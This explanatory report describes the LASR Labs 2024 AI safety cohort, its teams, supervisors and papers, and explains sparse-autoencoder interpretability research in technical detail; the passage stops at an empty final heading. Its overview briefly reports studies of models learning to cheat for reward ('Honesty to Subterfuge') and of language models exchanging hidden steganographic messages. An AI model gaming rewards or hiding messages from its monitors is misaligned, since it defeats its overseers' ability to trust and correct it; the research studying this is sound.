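# The LASR Labs 2024 cohort: supervisors, projects and published papers

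## The 2024 programme, its teams and its papers

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) is a full-time programme in which small teams each write a paper on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An experienced researcher supervises each team. The programme, formerly called AI Safety Hub Labs, recruits people who hope to take a technical job in the field within about a year. Past participants range from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google.

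The summer 2024 round led to five papers. Three are in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, and they study language models, the systems behind chatbots. The other two study how models behave.

### How the round ran

In its call for applicants, LASR Labs planned 12 weeks of work, from 1 July to 20 September 2024, at the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). LISA is a co-working space that also houses Apollo Research and other AI safety organisations. Applicants filled in a form by 24 April, then took a technical test and had an interview. LASR offered travel expenses and weekday meals but listed no stipend. Later rounds pay a stipend, which was £11,000 in 2025 and is £15,000 in the latest call.

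Participants arrived without projects and spent the first week reading and criticising about 12 candidate projects, because the organisers regard judging which questions are worth pursuing as a skill that often takes many years to learn. At the end of the week, participants stated their preferences and LASR matched them into teams of four. The teams then had 11 weeks to run the experiments and submit a paper as a preprint or to a workshop or conference.

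At least one team kept close to this timetable. Janiak and colleagues presented their project on the programme's final day and posted the first version of the resulting paper on 25 September, five days after the planned end.

Erin Robertson and Charlie Griffin organised the round. Two of the papers thank them both for guidance or for making the project possible, and a third thanks Robertson for guidance and Griffin for feedback. One participant credited "Erin and Charlie" with finding the research mentors and, in the first week, introducing the field's main ideas. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, was already advertising the next round on 7 October.

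### Teams and supervisors

David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train to split a model's internal state into readable parts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that these parts can fail to respond to inputs that fit their apparent meaning. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the team, according to its blog post, *[Paper] A is for Absorption*. The other interpretability team also ran its experiments with SAEs that Bloom had trained and released.

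That other team wrote two papers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) tests whether a model responds to artificial internal states built from SAE parts as it does to real ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) maps how far a model's internal state can be pushed before its output changes. Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova, Chatrik Singh Mangat and Jett Janiak co-wrote both, and Jacek Karwowski of the University of Oxford joined them on the second. In its blog posts on the two papers, the team names Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research as its supervisor.

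It is less certain who supervised the reward-hacking paper. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that see their score and try again will learn to cheat. Four of its five authors give LASR Labs as their affiliation, and the last is Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research. The paper names no supervisor, but Balesni very probably supervised the team, because Bloom and Heimersheim are also listed last on the papers they supervised, and LASR Labs has said that its supervisors included people from Apollo.

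The remaining paper on LASR's list, "Hidden in Plain Text: Emergence and Mitigation of Steganographic Collusion in LLMs", studied whether language models could come to exchange hidden messages and how to reduce this.

| Paper | Authors | Supervisor | Subject | NeurIPS 2024 workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, *A is for Absorption* | David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka, Hardik Bhatnagar, Satvik Golechha, Joseph Bloom | Joseph Bloom (Decode Research) | Reliability of SAE latents | InterpretableAI |
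| Giglemiani and colleagues, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* | Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Jett Janiak, Stefan Heimersheim | Stefan Heimersheim (Apollo Research) | Artificial activations built from SAE latents | ATTRIB |
| Janiak and colleagues, *Characterizing stable regions* | Jett Janiak, Jacek Karwowski, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova, Stefan Heimersheim | Stefan Heimersheim (Apollo Research) | Sensitivity of the output to changes in activations | SciForDL |
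| McKee-Reid and colleagues, *Honesty to Subterfuge* | Leo McKee-Reid, Christoph Sträter, Maria Angelica Martinez, Joe Needham, Mikita Balesni | Probably Mikita Balesni (Apollo Research) | Reward hacking through reflection | SoLaR and SafeGenAi |
| *Hidden in Plain Text* | Not on LASR's list | Not on LASR's list | Hidden messages between language models | Accepted, according to LASR; workshop not on its list |

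LASR published no count of its teams, but the author lists suggest there were four: one each for the absorption, reward-hacking and hidden-message papers, and one for the two papers supervised by Heimersheim. At the planned four people per team, the cohort would have had about 16 members. The teams also read each other's drafts. Giglemiani and colleagues thank Needham, Chanin and Dulka for comments, and Janiak and colleagues thank Wilken-Smith.

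### Where the papers appeared

In its call for the summer 2025 round, LASR Labs stated that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five of the 2024 papers. Public listings confirm this for four of them. NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its workshops are side meetings on narrower topics, with lighter review than the main conference, and they often accept preliminary work.

The NeurIPS site lists the synthetic-activations paper, with Petrova and colleagues as authors, as a poster at Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB). The stable-regions work went to a workshop that the preprint record calls Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning and the NeurIPS site calls Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks, evidently the same event. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave the workshop version a different title, *Boundaries of stable regions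 in activation space of LLMs become sharper*. They report the same experiments on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and describe them as preliminary.

The bibliographic site ML Anthology lists the reward-hacking paper twice, under SoLaR and under SafeGenAi. In the SoLaR abstract, McKee-Reid and colleagues cover two OpenAI models and write that reflection during training "increases" one model's tendency to learn to cheat. In the preprint, they cover four models and have changed the verb to "may increase". The weaker wording is the better one to use when citing the training result.

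Of the cohort's papers, the absorption paper received the most recognition. Chanin and four colleagues first presented it at the InterpretableAI workshop. Satvik Golechha joined them for a later version, which the NeurIPS 2025 main conference accepted and selected for a talk, which few accepted papers receive. The talk took place on 4 December 2025 in the session *Oral 4A Language Model 2*.

It is unclear from LASR's publicity which cohort earned a NeurIPS talk. Nawab (2026), writing for the programme in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, attributes one to the spring 2025 cohort. The latest call from LASR Labs lists three papers at the NeurIPS 2025 main conference, "one selected for an oral presentation". Neither notice names the paper. If the three include every LASR paper at the conference, the talk must be the absorption paper's, and Nawab credits the wrong cohort. Otherwise, a spring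 2025 paper also earned a talk, and LASR left the absorption paper out of its count. The first explanation seems more likely, since a programme with two talks would have good reason to advertise both, but the notices don't give enough detail to confirm it.

### A related paper from outside the cohort

People sometimes count a sixth paper among the cohort's output, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025). It argues that SAEs do not uncover a single, complete list of a model's basic features. The bibliography of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists it as published in 2025 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference.

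The paper by Leask and colleagues is not LASR's work. LASR leaves it off its list of 2024 outputs, and none of its eight authors gives LASR as an affiliation. The MATS Program, a separate scheme that pairs new researchers with mentors in Berkeley, lists Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Michael Pearce as MATS fellows on its page about the paper. The confusion arises because Joseph Bloom, a co-author, also supervised LASR's absorption team, and because that team's paper, by Chanin and colleagues, covers a similar subject. Both papers ask whether the units an SAE finds are the right ones. They are best read together, since Chanin and colleagues name an early version of Leask's method as a possible remedy for the problem they found.

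### What participants thought and where they went

All the outcome figures come from LASR. In its autumn 2024 call, LASR reported that participants in the last round rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10 on average. It also reported a net promoter score of +75 (the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below). These scores are high, but they come from very few people. LASR did not publish the number of responses, but in a cohort of about 16, one person moving from a 9 to an 8 would lower the net promoter score by roughly six points.

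LASR names employers of its alumni but does not break them down by year. Before the 2024 round, it reported that three members of the previous cohort worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, and that another had joined the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. By the call for summer 2025, the list had grown to include Apollo Research and the funder Open Philanthropy. Some of the alumni at the added employers may be from the 2024 cohort. LASR now says that 90% of all its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it does not define what counts as such work. The programme selects people who are already looking for these jobs, so we cannot tell from the figure how many would have found one anyway.

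Golechha, who joined the absorption paper as an independent researcher, is now on LASR's list of supervisors, with a post at the AI Security Institute. Heimersheim is still on the list.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Three of the five papers rest on the same few ideas about how a language model stores information.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. In the models that Janiak and colleagues compared, an activation has between 896 and 4,096 numbers.

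Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each reads the vector and adds its own output to it:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running total is the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains that the addition matters because the residual stream at any layer can be treated as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can look in this one place to see what the model has computed so far, or test a guess by changing the vector there and letting the remaining layers run.

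The individual numbers in an activation mean little on their own. A common view, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model represents each property of the input, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. One such feature might be "this text is in French". An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. Giglemiani and colleagues caution that there is good evidence that many features are directions, but that the claim that all of them are is more speculative.

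Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. For example, three features in a two-dimensional plane could have directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length 1, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only the first feature is present, the activation is d₁, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero correctly gives the first feature at full strength and the others as absent. If the first and second features are both present, the activation is d₁ + d₂ and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the same procedure finds the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three are present, the directions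 cancel and no feature can be detected.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions when nobody knows them in advance. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation â of the original:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b_enc and b_dec are vectors, all of which the SAE learns from a large sample of activations. The function σ sets negative values to zero, as in the example of the plane. Each entry of f is a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training makes a loss of this form as small as possible:

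loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The second adds up the latents' values, which penalises using many of them, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A higher λ makes the SAE reconstruct each activation from fewer latents, but somewhat less accurately. Some designs drop the penalty and instead allow a fixed number of latents to be active for each token.

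Researchers describe an SAE by its width (its total number of latents) and its L0 (the average number active per token). A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. One SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined closely has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so fewer than one latent in 250 is active on a typical token.

An SAE's loss rewards compact and accurate reconstruction of a model's activations on whatever text the researcher supplies. It does not measure how the model uses those activations, so a latent that helps with reconstruction need not match a feature the model uses. Heimersheim raised this problem in a blog post about whether SAEs find the features a model itself has learned. In the post's imaginary example, a language model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia text. The SAE will probably produce a latent for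 Wikipedia's citation style, although that style was absent from the model's training data and the model has no dedicated direction for it. Heimersheim wanted a way to distinguish such latents from the model's own features without consulting the data. The test would be whether someone given five latents from a real SAE and five invented ones with similar properties could identify the real ones from the model's behaviour alone. Heimersheim planned to explore the question with "the LASR Labs team I mentor".

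## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders recover a model's features

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check an SAE against, so Chanin and colleagues first trained an SAE on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They then used a real model and a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word.

### Feature absorption in a toy model

The artificial data had four features, each a vector of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. Each input was the sum of the features present. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature. When the features appeared independently of each other, it recovered all four perfectly.

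Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, so that feature 1 still appeared in 5% of inputs but only alongside feature 0. Many real properties form a hierarchy like this. For example, whenever the word "short" appears, a word that starts with S appears, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child.

This time the SAE recovered neither feature correctly. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 fired at the right times, but its direction had become a mixture of features 0 and 1. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, in which the latent for the child (feature 1) absorbs the direction of the parent (feature 0).

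The sparsity penalty explains why. The following calculation uses the paper's frequencies and assumes that decoder directions have length 1 and that the SAE reconstructs every input exactly. When both features are present, the activation is d₀ + d₁. An SAE without absorption needs two active latents, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. An SAE with absorption needs only one latent, which points along (d₀ + d₁)/√2 and has a value of √2, so the penalty is √2.

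| Input | Share of inputs | Cost of clean solution | Cost of absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 5% | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average per input | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Absorption therefore cuts the expected sparsity penalty for this pair by about a tenth and adds no reconstruction error. The paper's proof gives different figures because it lets the absorbing direction be longer than 1. There, the penalty on joint inputs falls from 2 to 1, and the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof also covers partial absorption. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the penalty on joint inputs is 2 − δ, so it falls as absorption increases. With directions of length 1, that penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases.

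Chanin and colleagues also tried messier versions, closer to real features. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, the parent's latent still fired on joint inputs, but only weakly. They call this partial absorption. On an input with both features at strength 1, the child's latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent's 0.22, a total well below 2. A milder form appeared when feature 1 sometimes occurred without its parent.

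Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed budget of active latents did not help either, because merging a parent feature with its child frees a latent to represent something else. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *C2R* that both constraints favour absorption among equally good reconstructions of a parent and child.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a related merger lowers the training loss. In their setting, k children of one parent are active at once, and a single shared latent can represent all of them with some reconstruction error. If α is the scale of what distinguishes each child, the shared latent gives a lower loss once the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1). This formula predicted the switch to a shared latent to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings they tested. They also call the merger absorption, but it erases the distinctions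 between the children, whereas the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found leaves exceptions in the parent.

### The first-letter experiments

For a real model, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They took SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers ran the SAEs on the residual stream at that new word.

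For comparison, the team trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction best separates, say, words starting with S from all others. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They scored both the probe and the latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases on which it fires).

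No SAE performed as well as the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be precise but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch more words but were less precise.

Some of the misses are harmless cases of feature splitting. In one SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L", and a researcher can find both latents and use them together. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever adding one more latent to a classifier raised its F1 by more than 0.03.

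In a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe for S classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

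Two ablations, experiments that remove a component to see what changes, showed that the model relies on this contribution. The team took the model's score for S, the right answer, and subtracted its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The team then removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the ablation. It had no significant effect, so the spelling information was in the absorbed direction and not in anything else the latent represents about the word.

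To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, they:

1. found the latent, or the group of split latents, that best detects the letter;
2. collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired, sampling 200 if there were more;
3. estimated how much each SAE latent affected the model's answer on those words;
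4. counted a word as absorbed if the most influential latent led the next by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and varied widely between letters. Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes the latents less precise. Every SAE the team tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

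The metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that, the model has already moved the first-letter information from the word's token to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word have little effect. The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since the metric misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The team set the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that a wide range of values would work equally well.

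A more important limit is that all these measurements concern spelling. Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents that seem to track bias or deception, because such a latent could fail to fire on exactly the cases that matter. The toy model gives good reason to expect these failures wherever features form a hierarchy, but the paper measures them only in the first-letter task.

Holes also seem to limit what researchers can do with latents. The team tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for a different one. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

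### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Absorption makes individual latents unreliable. Leask and colleagues asked more broadly whether the latents of any SAE could serve as canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further.

They tested completeness with SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, because it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE but not be added alongside them. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. A latent counted as novel if its similarity with every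 latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma.

The experiments covered eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. The larger SAEs had novel latents as well as finer versions of old ones. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap twice as large as the larger SAE's. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. The error was still falling between 49,152 latents (1.21) and 98,304 (1.14), so there was no sign that even the largest SAEs had a complete set of latents.

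To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE, in this case the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and described each original latent with about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

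The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. To check that the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of one latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. This test is fairly easy because the wrong options were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often be enough.

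The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their latents are not atomic. Stitching shows directly that smaller SAEs miss information, since adding the missing latents reduces the error. The meta-SAE shows that combinations of more general directions can approximate many latents. It does not show that the model itself builds Einstein from those parts, because the model could have a dedicated Einstein feature whose direction happens to partly align with those of related concepts. The meta-SAE also trains under a sparsity constraint, so its parts may be distorted in the same way as the latents it describes.

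Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two small models and no very large SAEs. Their results therefore leave open whether a wide enough SAE on a frontier model would converge on a stable list of features, and whether another method would find canonical units. They are unsure whether such units exist, and they advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

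### How the two diagnoses fit together

Both papers attribute the problem to the pressure for sparsity, and the reduction in the sparsity penalty can be the same in each case. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe a blue square with one latent for "blue" and one for "square", for a penalty of 2, or with a single "blue square" latent, for a penalty of √2 if the two directions are at right angles.

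However, composition needs an SAE with spare latents, because replacing all the colours and shapes with combinations takes nine latents instead of six. Absorption can occur without spare latents, as it did in the toy SAE, which had exactly one latent per feature. A researcher can therefore limit composition by choosing a narrower SAE, but this does not get rid of absorption, and the narrower SAE misses more information.

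Chanin and colleagues assume that "starts with S" is a real feature that a better SAE would recover, while Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs of any size lead to one correct list of features. The Einstein latent fits both accounts, since absorption would leave a parent direction like "words starting with a capital E" inside it. Some of what looks like composition may therefore be absorption, and fixing absorption might also make latents more atomic.

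### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that it no longer rewards absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss added up the errors of all five reconstructions. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", and the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", that dictionary's reconstruction has an error that no later latent can correct.

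On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents (an L0 of 40), the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It also needed only one latent per first letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting gives no direct protection when parent and child are in the same dictionary from the start. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

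Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together. The reconstruction term causes this, not the sparsity penalty, and the mixing gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Changing the width therefore reduces one fault but worsens another. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design, and the researchers proposed a revised version of that SAE.

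Jin and colleagues instead changed the penalty. An ordinary penalty treats each input separately. Theirs is based on the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values over a whole batch of inputs. For 100 inputs with the frequencies of the toy model, the penalty would be √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 for the clean solution and √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 for the absorbed one, so absorption is now penalized more. To avoid merging unrelated features, the full method applies the penalty only to latents that point in similar directions. The mathematical guarantee depends on the relative strength of the two features' signals, and the required condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. *Tree SAE* (2026) continues the work on hierarchical designs.

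### Do separate training runs agree?

Canonical units must also be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and matched the latents of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

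In an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between training runs. The share was 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so any single run misses features that a researcher might want.

The 30% figure comes from one large SAE. Agreement between seeds was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for those with a fixed number of active latents per token, and higher for narrower SAEs than for wider ones. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because allowing more latents to fire per token, which should reduce absorption, lowered agreement.

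Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less worrying results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the model and SAE were smaller than those behind the 30% figure. The latents that almost never reappeared fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did.

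The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their axes within it seem to vary with the seed. The individual latents are still not unique, but a run that lacks a particular latent may still capture the same information.

### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its measures and found that two should not be used. Both are meant to show whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. At some settings, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. On one of the two measures, a perfect SAE built from known features also scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues had used both measures as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, so that part of their case is now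 weak.

Chanin left the absorption metric out of the audit because the metric detects one specific failure and does not score general quality. The audit therefore provides no evidence for or against the metric and no estimate of how noisy it is. The gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is probably too large to be noise, but small differences in absorption between designs could be noise.

The audit also includes a large version of the toy-model test. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies. With almost every SAE, a classifier using 16 latents could detect individual features with over 99% accuracy. But when Chanin matched the latents with the true features, the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs was only between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 means perfect recovery.

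## Experiments that perturb a model's activations

Heimersheim's team looked for features without using labels such as a word's first letter. They changed an activation slightly, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the result changed. If a model computes with certain directions, a push along one of them should change the result more than a push in another direction.

### The experiment behind both papers

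Both cohort papers extend an experiment that Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They gave GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, sequences of 10 tokens. They added a vector to the last token's residual stream after the first layer and gradually increased the vector's size. At each size, they compared the activation after the final layer and the model's predictions with those from an unperturbed run.

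Their reason for doing this was superposition. A model that computes with many overlapping features should need error correction, Heimersheim and Mendel's term for suppressing the small amounts of noise that the features add to each other's readings. They drew two predictions from this idea:

- **Activation plateaus:** small pushes away from a real activation should barely change the output.
- **Sensitive directions:** a push along a feature's direction should end the plateau sooner than a push in a random direction.

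The second prediction makes sense if noise suppression works like a threshold. Each activation vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. A push of length 1 along a feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1, while a random push of the same length typically changes it by about 1/√768, or 0.04, so a random push must be much longer to cross the threshold.

Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of features, so they perturbed activations along the direction from one real activation to another, reasoning that two real activations differ in relatively few features. For comparison, they drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. As expected, the model's predictions barely changed around real activations until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees, but began to change at once around random activations.

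These results do not show that the model corrects errors in superposed features. A reader, Lawrence, commented on the post that they would follow from two more ordinary facts: a good model's answers don't change with small variations in the text, and the model reads information along particular directions. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that the first fact does not explain how this insensitivity works. The difference between real and random directions disappeared when the team perturbed the last layer instead of an early one, so it probably arises in the layers between, not in the final conversion to probabilities.

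### Artificial activations made from latents

If an SAE has found the model's features, it should be possible to build a convincing activation out of latents. In the simplest version of this idea, the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis, an activation is just a collection of latents with no further structure, so any combination of latents with plausible values should behave like a real activation.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. They started from a real activation A and moved it in 100 steps towards a target:

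A(n) = A + 0.5 · n · D

Here n is the step number and D is the unit vector pointing from A to the target. For each run, they recorded the step at which the final-layer activation was changing fastest. They measured the distance between activations rather than the change in predictions because KL divergence, the usual measure of that change, gives a step-shaped curve even for a push just before the output, where no layers remain to create a plateau.

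They built their baseline targets by replacing each active latent in A with one that fires about as often, and giving the replacement the same value. The structured targets also copied some of the geometry of real activations:

1. Find the latent with the highest value in A, and list the 100 latents that fire about as often as it does.
2. From that list, choose the latent whose cosine similarity with A's top latent is closest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations. This becomes the new top latent.
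3. Replace every other active latent in A with one that has the same similarity to the new top latent as the original had to the old one.
4. Give each new latent the value of the one it replaces, and decode the result into an activation.

The team ran 1,000 perturbations towards each type of target. They compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here, each distribution shows the share of runs that have passed their point of fastest change by a given step. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 0.45 means the shares differ by 45 percentage points at the step where they are furthest apart.

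| Target | Mean step of fastest change | KS distance from real, fixed steps | KS distance from real, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Random activation | 52.49 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 51.30 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Baseline | 49.61 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Structured | 43.48 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, structured targets came much closer to real ones than baseline targets did. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that the relationships between latents matter, so a bag of latents is not enough.

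The last column weakens that conclusion. Structured targets lie closer to the starting activation than baseline targets do, which makes the jump happen earlier. To remove this effect, the team repeated the experiment with steps of 1% of the distance to the target. The gap then shrank, with structured targets scoring 0.22 and the baseline 0.27, and latents chosen at random did better than either, at 0.19. (The appendix text ranks the random choice below the other two, but its figures show the opposite.) The best score, 0.17, came from structured targets without the similarity requirement on the top latent. All these combinations still resembled real activations far more than random points did, so latents capture something about the model. But most of the evidence in this test that their arrangement matters seems to come from differences in distance to the target.

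The plateau test gives better evidence against the bag of latents. The team pushed each type of activation towards a random one and recorded how far they had to push before the final-layer activation moved by 20. Real activations had the flattest surroundings, baseline activations had the steepest, and structured ones looked much like random points. The team found that SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference. The structured recipe therefore reproduced the model's sensitivity to a direction but not the plateau. The experiments covered one layer of one small model. The team also did not try to match which latents tend to fire together, so a better recipe might pass both tests.

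### A problem with the directions

Both tests reuse a choice of direction that Heimersheim soon came to doubt. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that pushing an activation x towards a target t moves it in the direction t − x, which both adds the target and removes part of the original activation. The removal may have a large effect whatever the target is.

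On about 2 million tokens, they compared such pushes with directions of the form t₁ − t₂, where neither t₁ nor t₂ is the original activation. The new directions changed the output less. More importantly, the difference between real and random activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the July post expressing less confidence in the sensitive-directions result.

Giglemiani and colleagues cite this work but still use directions that subtract the starting activation. Their sensitivity results may have the same problem, though Lee and Heimersheim did not test this directly, because they worked at layer 6 and measured changes in predictions. The plateau results are less likely to be affected, since they compare starting points rather than directions. Lee and Heimersheim also saw plateaus in their curves.

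### Stable regions

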